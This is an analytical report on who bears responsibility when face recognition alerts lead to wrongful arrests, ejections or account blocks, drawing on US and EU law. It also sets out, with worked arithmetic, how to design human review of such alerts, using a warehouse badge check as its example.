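A wrong alert usually passes through several organisations before anyone acts on it. One organisation can have more than one role, as Uber did when it ran both the software and the review.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know at the time | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Accuracy, default settings, terms of use | Error rates in tests, but little about any one case | The customer misused the product |
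| Database owner | Which pictures are searched, who may search them, what training they need | Who searches and how often | We supply leads, not identifications |
| Organisation that installed the tool | Thresholds, staffing, written rules | How often its alerts have been wrong, if it keeps records | We had a policy and an employee broke it |
| Reviewer | Whether to pass on an alert, and in what words | The pictures, the scores and the other candidates | I only passed on a possibility |
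| Supervisor | Whether the action goes ahead | Mostly what subordinates report | I relied on what they told me |
| Person who acts | The stop, arrest or ejection, and any questions beforehand | Documents, denials and other facts about the person | The system or my superior told me |

The parties who know most about the error rate know least about the person, and vice versa. A vendor may have tested its software on millions of faces but never heard of Dillon. The detective, Scott O'Connell, had heard Dillon's denial but didn't know what a 93% score meant. Each party can truthfully say it didn't know something important, so it also matters what each could easily have found out.

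Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail in Missouri after police ran a face recognition search on a blurry picture of a hooded man in a medical mask who had attacked a security guard. In August 2026 Gatlin added Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), to his lawsuit, alleging that its Rekognition software was defective. In its defence, AWS said that its terms prohibit police from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations and that it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*.

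The defence is partly reasonable, because no vendor can supervise every search. But a prohibition that the vendor doesn't check protects the vendor more than it protects the people in a mugshot database. AWS could ask a police department what it uses the feature for without looking at any pictures. It is still unclear which version police used in 2021 and whether the software malfunctioned.

MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer of The Washington Post report that St. Louis policy labeled face search results "nonscientific" and prohibited officers from using them as the sole basis for any decision. A detective still built a case against one of the several people the search returned.

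### The Pinellas response

The Pinellas sheriff's office says that face search results are never "matches" and that an officer must establish probable cause independently. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office attributes Dillon's arrest to "a people problem", not to its software. The sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, chairs the National Sheriffs' Association's working group on face recognition, so other departments may well take the same position.

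Much of the response is right. Nobody at Pinellas could have known that Dillon had a scar on his face or that the suspect was a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from Dillon's home. O'Connell allegedly knew both, and he had a duty to tell the judge the truth. He also had months to investigate. Police search vehicle registers too, and few people would expect the registry to pay if a detective arrested the wrong owner of a white van. Dillon's own lawyer, Nathan Wessler, called the search result "a possible match — a lead" in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). The two sides therefore agree that the result was a lead, but disagree about who had to make sure that police treated it as one.

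A face search differs from a vehicle register, though, because nearly everyone it returns is innocent, so the owner of a face database has more reason to care who receives the results.

Pinellas also decides who may use FACES. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that 221 agencies have access and that the algorithms come from Idemia, a French company. Pinellas says its agreement with Jacksonville Beach required officers to take training before using the system. It called the accusation that it had failed to train officers "patently false" in a statement carried by Good Morning America.

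Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed O'Connell a name. A training requirement for people who log in may not cover the detective who acts on the result.

ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the training materials left users to decide whether two faces matched without explaining how. It also alleges that Pinellas did not audit accuracy or other agencies' use, although FACES handled more than 8,000 searches a month. Following up 1% of those searches would mean about 80 enquiries a month and could show how often a lead resulted in an arrest without other evidence.

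Pinellas condemned arresting someone "solely" because his photograph came up in a search, but O'Connell also had the restaurant manager's identification from a line-up. Unless trainers warn officers that such a line-up isn't independent evidence, an officer could follow the training and still do what O'Connell did.

No court has ruled on the Pinellas position. The suit originally demanded that the office change its policies, StateScoop reported, but Dillon's lawyers have since dropped the sheriff as a defendant and stopped naming FACES. Pinellas had no part in the arrest if Walters used another system. If he used FACES, O'Connell still seems to deserve most of the blame and Pinellas some of it, because Pinellas had set the conditions for using a tool whose misuse was easy to predict.

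### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about "the problem of many hands." When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result, even when several of them are at fault. Suppose Walters should have warned O'Connell that the result was only a lead, but O'Connell would have ignored the warning. Walters can then truthfully say that his omission made no difference, and O'Connell can truthfully say that nobody warned him.

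A second Jacksonville arrest involved even more people. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the arrest of Nick, a supermarket assistant manager whose surname it withholds. Someone had sent Nick's photographs to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Sheriff's officers identified Nick through a face search and charged him with soliciting a child. A judge signed the warrant and prosecutors pursued the case, which later failed. The court clerk then took more than a year to remove the record from a public database. The case cost the family $45,000 in legal fees and lost wages.

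The software had correctly identified Nick as the man in the photographs, so the vendor and the database owner had no false match to answer for. Biometric Update reports that another man had copied the photographs from Nick's Facebook page. Somebody needed to ask whether Nick had sent them, and the police, the prosecutors and the judge all had the chance to do so.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest a failure takes too much of the blame, which protects the reputation of an automated system that the person barely controlled. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

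The principal in the Kenwood gun alert fits this description fairly well. The vendor claimed that the software process "functioned as intended", and the police claimed that their response was appropriate. If both are right, she is almost the only person left to blame, although other people designed the notification in which she missed the cancellation.

O'Connell doesn't fit it well. He could have dropped the case at any point over more than seven months, and nothing in the software forced him to ask for a warrant. His employer hasn't blamed him much either. The ACLU alleges that Jacksonville Beach police neither investigated the wrongful arrest nor retrained anyone. The department promoted him to corporal in December 2024, about six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charge.

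Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone helps us ask whether blame matches control, but it shouldn't excuse everyone who acts on a machine's result. It applies well to a reviewer who has four seconds per alert, but hardly at all to a detective who has seven months.

### Is the law missing, or the evidence?

Many lawyers would say these cases need no new theory of responsibility, because courts have always dealt with harm that several people caused together. Ordinary law already holds officers responsible for misleading sworn statements and manufacturers responsible for defective products. Dillon's lawyers divide the blame in the usual way, accusing O'Connell of the omissions, Walters of the unqualified "93% match", and both agencies of inadequate rules and training. On this view, Dillon knows whom to blame but needs evidence, such as Walters's email and the list of other candidates.

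Gatlin's case supports this view. The case against him weakened when his lawyer obtained body-camera footage of the line-up. It showed that the injured guard was at first inclined to pick another man, and that an officer then encouraged the guard to consider details such as complexion and clothing. A judge excluded the identification in February 2024 under ordinary rules on fair line-ups, and prosecutors dismissed the charges the next month.

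Immunity can also block a claim, even when the evidence is strong. In the Reno casino case, a camera recorded the encounter and the officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. Better evidence would hardly have helped Jason Killinger's claim over the arrest, because the judge gave the officer immunity for it.

### Suing American officers and cities

People who say state or local police violated their constitutional rights usually sue under Section 1983, a federal law. Dillon accuses O'Connell and Walters of malicious prosecution, which in his case means causing his arrest through a warrant that lacked probable cause. Like Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky, he has to show that an accurate application wouldn't have justified the warrant, and he may also have to overcome a qualified immunity defense.

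In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer can be liable for requesting a warrant, even if a judge signed it, when any reasonably competent officer would have known that the evidence was too weak. But in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the court treated approval by a supervisor, a prosecutor and a judge as a sign that the officers had acted reasonably. A series of careless approvals can therefore strengthen an officer's defence. Such approvals should help O'Connell less if he withheld evidence from the people who gave them.

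Judges and prosecutors are even harder to sue. Judges have absolute immunity from damages for their rulings, and prosecutors have it for decisions to bring charges. Jacksonville Beach police refer Dillon to the State Attorney's Office, but he probably can't recover damages from the prosecutors there.

Private employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes, but under Section 1983 a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train officers counts if it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights, and courts usually look for a pattern of similar violations by the same city's employees. This is a problem for Dillon because his lawyers' list is mostly arrests by other departments, but he can argue instead that the need for training was obvious. Gatlin made a similar argument, and in October 2025 a federal magistrate judge let his failure-to-train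 claim proceed, though at that stage she had to accept his allegations as true.

Later plaintiffs will have more evidence that the danger was obvious. Biometric Update reports that a Washington Post examination of detailed records from 23 police departments, published in January 2025, found that 15 had arrested at least one person identified by software without independent evidence against that person. The ACLU alleges that in March 2026 the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's reliance on an "85% match" and a line-up led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson, who had been at work in North Carolina at the time of the crime. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job and his home. The Post's findings and Richardson's arrest came after Dillon's arrest in 2024, so they could not have served as warnings then, but they would count against a department that still provides no training.

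Cities don't have qualified immunity, so a claim against a city can survive after the claim against its officer fails. Killinger could therefore still win damages from Reno over its training. Cities also usually pay on their officers' behalf. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found that officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs received in the police civil rights cases she studied. The threat of a lawsuit therefore probably deters a careless detective less than the law's focus on him suggests.

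### Fines and Europe's product liability rules

A regulator can demand an organisation's records without waiting for a victim to prove a case, and its fines, such as the Dutch fine against Uber, fall on the organisation rather than the employee closest to the decision. The fines go to the state, but EU data protection law separately lets people claim compensation from an organisation whose breach caused them financial loss or distress. The United States has no national regulator that fines police departments for misusing face searches.

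The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some victims a claim against the software's maker. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, so a vendor might not escape liability merely by prohibiting a common use in its terms.

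The directive also deals with part of the many-hands problem. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause the harm, the mistake doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim. A vendor therefore couldn't pay the victim less by showing that a reviewer should have caught the error.

The directive covers only some of the harm a wrong alert can do. It provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination, a night in a cell or lost earnings on their own. If newly sold software had led to Killinger's arrest in the EU, his shoulder injury might have qualified. An Uber driver who lost only his income would have to rely on other laws.

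The victim must also prove that the product was defective. One false match may not be enough, because nobody can reasonably expect face recognition never to make a mistake. To make this easier to prove, courts can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

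### What defendants aren't told

Victims can't use any of these routes against a vendor or database owner if they don't know that software was involved. State law sets the time limit for a Section 1983 claim, often two or three years, and a search can stay secret for longer than that.

Willie Allen Lynch knew about the search in his case but couldn't examine it. In 2015 an analyst at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office sent detectives his photograph as the probable culprit in a $50 crack cocaine deal, although FACES had given the match a low score. She later testified that she didn't understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch wanted to see the other candidates so he could argue that one of them was the dealer. A Florida appeals court upheld his conviction in 2018, partly because he couldn't show that the other faces resembled his, which he had no way to do without seeing them.

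In June 2023 a New Jersey appeals court reached a very different decision in *State v. Arteaga*. Police investigating an armed robbery had sent security footage to New York's police department, whose face search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from sets of photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the search, and prosecutors objected that the search had only produced a lead and wasn't part of their evidence. The court ordered prosecutors to hand over information including the software's error rates, the original and edited pictures, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. It said the defence needed this material to test the search's reliability and to argue that someone else had committed the robbery.

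The court was right to reject the prosecutors' objection. Police cite the lead-only rule to reassure people that nobody will go to prison because of a face search, but prosecutors can use the same rule to stop a defendant from examining the search. A lead that determines whose photograph witnesses see affects the evidence at trial, even if nobody mentions the lead there.

*Arteaga* binds only New Jersey's trial courts, and it mainly helps defendants who already know about a search. A Maryland law in force since October 2024 goes further by requiring the state to tell defendants that police used face recognition and which system and database they searched. Since 2021, Washington State has required agencies to disclose such searches before trial. These laws do little for someone who pleads guilty before receiving the disclosure, or for a shopper whom a guard turns away without calling the police.

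Dillon learned about the search because O'Connell had quoted its "93% match" in the warrant application. That sentence helped persuade a judge to authorise Dillon's arrest, but it also named Walters, whom Dillon is now suing.

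## How to design a review that can change the outcome

Each of the main cases had its own weak point, and a fix for one would often have done nothing for another.

| Case | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School gun alert | Three people cancelled it within two minutes | The principal missed the cancellation |
| Robert Dillon, Florida | Nothing before the arrest | The detective allegedly left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application |
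| Metropolitan Police, 12 false alerts in 2025 | Nobody was arrested after officers talked to them | Comparing pictures prevented contact in at most four cases |
| Jason Killinger, Reno | Fingerprints cleared him after the arrest | The officer explained away a valid driving licence |
| Danielle Horan, Manchester | Her bank records cleared her after two ejections | Nobody checked the till record before listing her |
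| M-J-M-A-, Oregon | The officer doubted the match | ICE had already detained her, and moved her anyway |
| Uber drivers | Nothing before a temporary block | The regulator found that no person had looked first |

A more careful look at the pictures might have helped Dillon, but not Horan or the student at Kenwood. A procedure therefore has to cover what happens before and after someone looks at the screen.

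The Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber, issued guidance on human review in July 2025. The regulator's announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guidance as practical help. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) therefore overstates it in saying that it requires manageable workloads and genuine authority to override. Many of the worked examples appear in the March consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The ICO's audit toolkit, the British equivalent, separates what the regulator expects from options an organisation might consider. Neither the Dutch draft nor the toolkit cites a trial of a complete review procedure, so most of the steps below are based on advice, arithmetic and the cases above.

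### A borrowed badge

Suppose a company runs several warehouses with a camera above every turnstile. Software compares each person's face with the photograph on their badge and raises an alert if the two don't seem to match, because the person may be using a borrowed badge. One control room reviews the alerts from all the sites. It gets 40 an hour, of which one is correct.

At 5:52 on a January morning, Rosa comes in using her own badge, with her hood up and a scarf over her chin. Her badge photograph is six years old, and the software raises an alert. Nobody in the control room knows that she is the badge's owner, so the company has to decide whether to suspend the badge and discipline her for lending it.

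The company should settle in advance what an alert can lead to, starting with the actions that are easiest to undo.

| Action | What Rosa loses if the alert is wrong | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| The turnstile asks her to lower her hood and look again | Ten seconds | Nothing |
| A guard asks who she is | A minute and some embarrassment | One reviewer upholds the alert |
| Her badge stops opening restricted rooms | Some of her usual tasks, but no pay | Two reviewers uphold it |
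| She goes home on full pay | Some standing with her colleagues | The guard can't establish who she is, and a manager agrees |
| Written warning | A clean record | Outside evidence and a hearing |
| Dismissal | Her income | The same, plus approval from a second manager |

The second action takes little effort and is useful, because a guard who has seen Rosa every morning for six years has better evidence than the camera provides. The fourth action is harder to undo than it looks, because the company can pay her for the day but can't make her colleagues forget that a guard walked her out.

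A suspension without pay would also raise a legal problem. In its draft guidance, the ICO says that freezing a bank account over possible fraud can be a significant decision because of its effect on the person's finances. Stopping a warehouse worker's wages looks similar. The ICO also says that an organisation that can't tell which people a decision will significantly affect should apply the safeguards to all of them.

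### What the reviewer has to decide

The statement that Rosa lent her badge combines three claims: someone else came through the turnstile, that person was carrying her badge, and she had given it to them. The face comparison is evidence only for the first. The badge log supports the second, but the third needs other evidence, since Rosa could have lost the badge or accidentally swapped jackets with a colleague. If a reviewer is 90% sure that the face belongs to someone else, and 60% of cases where someone uses another person's badge are deliberate loans, the chance that Rosa lent hers is only 54%.

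The control room should therefore answer only whether this is someone other than Rosa. A manager can decide later whether she lent the badge and what penalty would be fair. The control room also needs an answer besides yes and no. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns in its draft that a yes-or-no screen can remove solutions that a person would have found before the software arrived. An answer of "can't tell" would justify sending the guard to ask the person's name, but nothing more.

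The reviewer should first see the two pictures without a score, a red border or the word "mismatch", and record an answer. The Dutch draft calls this cognitive forcing, and warns that what people see first tends to influence their later judgment. In face-matching experiments, this step produced only modest gains. It is less clear whether the reviewer should see a score afterward. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the supervisor that oversees data protection in EU institutions, includes showing a confidence score with each output. Showing the score after the first answer would fit both documents' advice. But scores didn't reliably help people in the experiments, so the company could also leave them out of the review and keep them for audits. If it does show them, a reviewer who changes an answer should have to name the detail in the pictures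 that led to the change.

Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that everything in their queue is an alert. The Dutch draft suggests mixing in random people whom the software did not select. In the warehouse, these would be ordinary entries that the software had passed. Reviewers would be less able to guess the software's answer and could find borrowed badges it had missed. But the extra reviews would take time and expose people to scrutiny for no reason.

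### Looking away from the screen

Before anyone disciplines Rosa, the manager needs evidence that doesn't come from the camera. Some records only look independent. Rosa's handheld scanner shows that she started picking orders at 6:04, but if the scanner unlocks with her badge, someone who borrowed the badge could have used it too. A supervisor who spoke to her at the six o'clock briefing is a much better source. So is a payroll terminal that requires a PIN, unless she has shared the PIN too.

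The Dutch draft has a similar example, in which software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. The reviewer could correct the mistake only because he had access to the calendar. The draft suggests asking whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if they don't, whether they can get it. That question is probably more useful than any question about their attitude.

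Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all look at the same evidence. Under the New York Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), an analyst compares the faces, other analysts review the choice, and a supervisor gives final approval. The policy also calls for a background check, but the analysts and supervisor mostly judge the same resemblance. Much therefore depends on the investigator, who must find corroborating evidence before making an arrest. The department says it has never arrested anyone solely because of a face search, but that doesn't rule out arrests like that of Trevis Williams, which followed both a face search and a line-up.

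The manager should also write down, before speaking to Rosa, what evidence would clear her. A manager who has written "supervisor saw her at the briefing" will find it harder to explain away the supervisor's account the way the officer in Reno explained away the driving licence.

Then someone has to ask Rosa. She should hear the date, time and turnstile, see both pictures, and be able to bring a colleague. She may know of evidence the company wouldn't think to look for, such as a driver who remembers her stopping to talk about his broken headlight. They should talk within a day or two, while people remember an ordinary morning and the site still has its footage.

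The Dutch draft says that contacting people can itself affect them badly, and advises training reviewers to consider alternatives. If the supervisor can clear a doubtful alert in a minute, Rosa need never know that the company suspected her. But once the company is considering a warning, it would be unfair to decide without contacting her.

### Three reviewers or four

Forty alerts an hour at three minutes each make 120 minutes of work, which would fill the whole hour for two reviewers. Two aren't enough even if they never take a break, because alerts arrive unevenly and reviewers can't work ahead during quiet periods, so the queue keeps growing. If the company wants reviewers busy at most 80% of the time, each provides 48 minutes an hour, and it needs $120/48 = 2.5$ reviewers, which rounds up to three.

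With three reviewers, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 80 seconds if alerts arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others. But badge alerts don't arrive at random. If 30 of the 40 come in the 15 minutes before a shift, three reviewers can handle only 15 in that time, and the last person in the queue waits about another 15 minutes. The company needs extra reviewers at 5:45, or a rule that lets people start work while they wait.

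The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. The EDPS goes further, suggesting a maximum number of reviews per shift and no other tasks during reviews. Neither specifies how long a review should take, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal length because it depends on the decision. That seems right, since three minutes may be plenty for comparing two faces but far too little for deciding whether an employee should keep their job.

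### What a second reviewer adds

EU law will require two people to separately confirm the results of some face searches, but not of a one-to-one badge check like this one. The EDPS checklist suggests a second, independent reviewer for decisions with serious effects, such as disciplinary proceedings.

Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of false alerts. Of 1,000 false alerts, the first reviewer accepts 100. If the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the second accepts 10 of those 100, and the error rate falls to 1%. But if half of the first reviewer's mistakes come from something that would fool anyone, such as a scarf and an old photograph, the second reviewer accepts those 50 and a few of the other 50, so the rate falls only to about 5%.

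This difference matters a great deal in the warehouse, where 39 of the 40 alerts each hour are false. We assume that reviewers uphold every correct alert.

| Review | False alerts upheld per hour | Upheld alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.9 | 20% |
| Two reviewers, unrelated mistakes | 0.4 | 72% |
| Two reviewers, half of mistakes shared | about 2 | about 33% |

The second review adds about 15 minutes of work an hour, because the second reviewer needs to see only the five or so alerts that the first reviewer upheld in that time. Three reviewers would then be busy 75% of the time. The second reviewer shouldn't know that a colleague has already upheld these alerts, so the system should mix them in with new ones. Adding two ordinary entries an hour as well would bring the load to 78%. Adding ten instead would bring it to 92%, and the company would need a fourth reviewer.

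The company can make the reviewers less likely to share the same mistakes by giving them different evidence. The first could compare the pictures, while the second rings the shift supervisor without seeing the pictures. If a scarf hides Rosa's chin from the camera, her supervisor can still recognise her voice.

When two reviewers disagree, the EDPS suggests a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. A third person studying the same pictures would only add another opinion, so it would be better to drop the alert unless someone finds new evidence. The company should also record how often its reviewers disagree, because if two people never disagree over hundreds of blurred faces, one of them is probably copying the other.

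### Permission to say no

Poland's job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into categories, and their advisers had formal authority to overrule it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a staff handbook stating that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". Advisers rarely overruled the algorithm. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, cites excessive workloads, insufficient training and unclear guidelines as reasons, as well as fear.

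Small features of a form can have a similar effect. If the override log that the ICO expects requires a typed reason to reject an alert but only a click to accept one, a tired reviewer will be tempted to accept. The warehouse should ask for a one-sentence reason for either decision.

Reviewers also need the practical means to use their authority. In another Dutch example, a manager sees at once that a performance alert names the wrong employee, but nobody has told him how to change it in the system. Rosa's reviewer needs a reject button that closes the alert and restores her badge. The reviewer should also be able to switch off a whole turnstile. If low sun causes one camera to send 15 alerts in an hour, rejecting them one at a time wastes everyone's time. EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says that reviewers should be able to use it without risk of reprisal.

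The ICO wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions. In the warehouse, they shouldn't report to the security manager who bought the system and has to justify its cost. The company also shouldn't punish them for honest mistakes, though it still has to find out who makes many. The Dutch draft supports both points and says monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning the algorithm. One way to limit this is to treat wrongly accepting an alert as seriously as wrongly rejecting one, since an employer will usually notice wrong rejections without help.

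### A suspension that ends by itself

If two reviewers uphold the alert and the guard can't find anyone who knows Rosa, the manager may send her home while the company checks. She should get full pay for that time, including any overtime she was due to work. The order to stay home should lapse at the start of her next shift unless a named manager has extended it in writing. If nobody acts on the case by then, Rosa returns to work and the alert closes with nothing on her record.

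Paying suspended workers also gives the company a reason to check alerts quickly. At €20 an hour, an eight-hour suspension costs €160. If reviewers share half their mistakes, they uphold about 16 false alerts in an eight-hour shift. Suspending everyone affected would cost more than €2,500, while having a guard question them first would cost less.

The deadline should apply to the investigation as well as to the suspension. If a company restores Rosa's badge but leaves the accusation open for three months, it has resolved only the easier part of the problem.

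### Keeping everyone's copy up to date

Rosa's alert may reach the gate guard, the shift supervisor, the personnel department and the badge system. Each message should link to the same live record, which shows "unverified", "upheld" or "rejected" in large type above the pictures. When the status changes, everyone who received the alert should get a new message, since people don't reopen a link to check whether they were wrong. New York's policy has a basic version of this. The investigator who asked for a face search also gets a report if the analysts find no acceptable match.

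The badge system is the easiest recipient to forget. If a reviewer rejects the alert at 5:57 but the doors only update overnight, Rosa still can't get into the loading bay at noon. The company can test for this delay every month by cancelling a dummy alert and measuring how long the new status takes to reach the guard, the supervisor and the doors.

### A reason, and someone else to appeal to

In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved in a decision. An entry that reads "Reviewed and confirmed" would pass a careless audit but doesn't show what the reviewer considered. A useful entry would be: "Lower face covered. Badge photo six years old. Supervisor spoke to her at 6:00. Rejected." If the manager upholds the alert, the entry should also give the strongest evidence against that conclusion.

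An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision and doesn't work for those who did. That person should look at the evidence before reading the manager's reasoning, for the same reason that the first reviewer shouldn't begin with the score. The appeal also needs a deadline. If Rosa wins, the company should correct her record and repay anything she has lost.

A successful appeal may reveal a wider problem. The ICO's toolkit calls for a way to review decisions again if, for example, there is "one rogue human reviewer". If the footage log shows that the reviewer never opened Rosa's clip, the company should check that reviewer's other cases instead of waiting for more appeals. The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis after failures rather than scapegoating. In this case, the analysis might show that the reviewer had 30 alerts in the queue.

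### What an override rate can tell you

The override rate is the share of alerts that reviewers reject. Companies like it because they can calculate it from a log, and Digital Policy Alert lists it among the measures in the final Dutch guidance. The consultation draft treats it as a starting point for further investigation, and it is useful for little more than that.

Reviewers at two sites could both reject 4% of alerts for very different reasons. At the first, the tool is excellent and the reviewers catch its few mistakes. At the second, half the alerts are wrong and the reviewers approve nearly everything. The log would look the same at both. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the British regulator's view that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't demonstrate that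 they had genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because there is nothing wrong with routinely agreeing with an accurate tool.

Planted alerts can separate the two sites. The company takes volunteers who used their own badges, presents their entries as mismatches, and counts how many of these false alerts the reviewers reject. It also has some volunteers swap badges, so that it can count how many correct alerts the reviewers reject. Let $a$ be the share of planted false alerts that reviewers reject, $b$ the share of planted correct alerts they reject, and $r$ the override rate on real alerts. If a share $f$ of the real alerts is false, then

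$$r = fa + (1-f)b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{r-b}{a-b}.$$

Suppose reviewers at the first site reject 95% of the planted false alerts and 2% of the correct ones. With an override rate of 4%, $f$ is $0.02/0.93$, or about 2%. The tool is accurate and the review works. At the second site, reviewers reject 5% of the planted false alerts and 3% of the correct ones, so they can barely tell false alerts from correct ones. With the same override rate, the formula gives 50%, but a small change in any of the three rates would change that result greatly. The second site now knows that its review is nominal, but it still doesn't know how accurate its tool is.

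The expected override rate also depends on the tool. In Rosa's warehouse, 39 alerts in 40 are false, so reviewers who catch 90% of the false ones will reject about 88% of all alerts. An override rate of 4% there would be enough to prove that the review was failing, even without planted alerts.

### How many alerts to plant

Suppose the company plants 200 false alerts over a few months and reviewers accept 10. The measured error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 9%, so the reviewers' true error rate is probably below the 10% the company had assumed. If the company had planted only 20 alerts and reviewers had accepted one, the measured rate would still be 5%, but the interval would run from below 1% to about 25%.

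Even 200 is too few to judge individual reviewers. If three reviewers get about 67 each and one accepts three, the interval for that reviewer's acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 13%. A bonus or warning based on that rate would mostly reflect luck.

The result also depends on which alerts the company plants. If it uses only clear pictures taken in July, it will learn little about how well reviewers judge people wearing hoods in January. The company should match the mix of real alerts, include some hard cases, and repeat the exercise whenever the supplier updates the software, since a new version may make different mistakes. A planted alert must never reach the guard or the badge system. EDPS similarly recommends planting anomalies only where they won't harm anyone or impair the reviewers' work.

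All three regulators mention planting alerts, but the ICO lists this only as an option to consider. None of them cites evidence that it makes reviewers more careful. Using planted alerts to measure reviewers' mistakes needs less proof, provided the alerts resemble real ones and reviewers can't spot them.

Someone also has to read real files to check whether a manager looked for outside evidence or listened to Rosa, because planted alerts don't show this. EDPS gives a 10% sample as an example and wants it to include different outcomes. Ten per cent of the 320 alerts in a shift is 32 files, or more than five hours' work at ten minutes each. The company could reasonably read every file that led to a suspension or a warning, but a much smaller share of the rejected alerts. It should still read some of those, because otherwise it would never find the borrowed badges its reviewers missed.

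### When there is no time

Suppose instead that the alert comes at 2:10 a.m. from the door of a room full of solvents, where an intruder could start a fire. The company can't wait for a hearing, but it can begin with the measures that are easiest to undo. The door can lock against entry, as long as it always opens from the inside. A guard can go there at once with the alert marked "unverified", while a reviewer compares the pictures and calls whoever is on the night rota.

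The review at Kenwood took about two minutes, so that is a reasonable limit here too. If the reviewer rejects the alert in that time, the guard turns back. If nobody answers, he carries on but treats the alert as unconfirmed. When he arrives, he should see who is there and ask what they are doing. He should not call the police until he or the reviewer has found something besides the mismatch, unless he sees something dangerous.

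The status and the power to call off the response must be in place during the emergency, but the second reviewer, the written reason and the appeal can come later. When the emergency is over, any disciplinary case should start from the beginning. By then the record will include a locked door and a guard running across the site. These show only that the company took the alert seriously, but they may look like evidence against the badge holder.

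### When to leave the tool switched off

The EDPS checklist says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly shouldn't go into use until someone has fixed the underlying problem. Taken literally, that would rule out the warehouse system, whose reviewers have to reject nearly every alert. It would also rule out some tools worth having. A system that finds one intruder among 40 alerts in a solvent store may justify the work of reviewing the false ones.

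A better test compares the value of a correct alert with the cost of finding it. Three reviewers paid €20 an hour each cost €60 an hour, and in that time the software finds one borrowed badge. If the borrower was clocking in a friend who was ten minutes late, the company has spent €60 to discover a loss of about €3 in wages. Under the less optimistic assumption about shared mistakes, it has also caused a guard to question two innocent people.

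Other problems should rule out a tool even if the sums look better. The company shouldn't use it for discipline if reviewers can't get evidence from outside the camera, or if they accept planted false alerts about as often as correct ones. It shouldn't switch the system on at all if it can't provide enough reviewers for the busiest 15 minutes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that attention to the details of human review can hide the possibility that the decision itself is unethical, and this applies to every step above. For example, a second reviewer and a fair appeal wouldn't justify timing employees' visits to the toilet.

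A company can switch a tool off in one place and keep it in another. If the solvent store produces two alerts an hour, reviewing them takes six minutes, and one person with a telephone can do it properly. At the main gate, the company could replace the tool with a supervisor who knows the morning shift by name.
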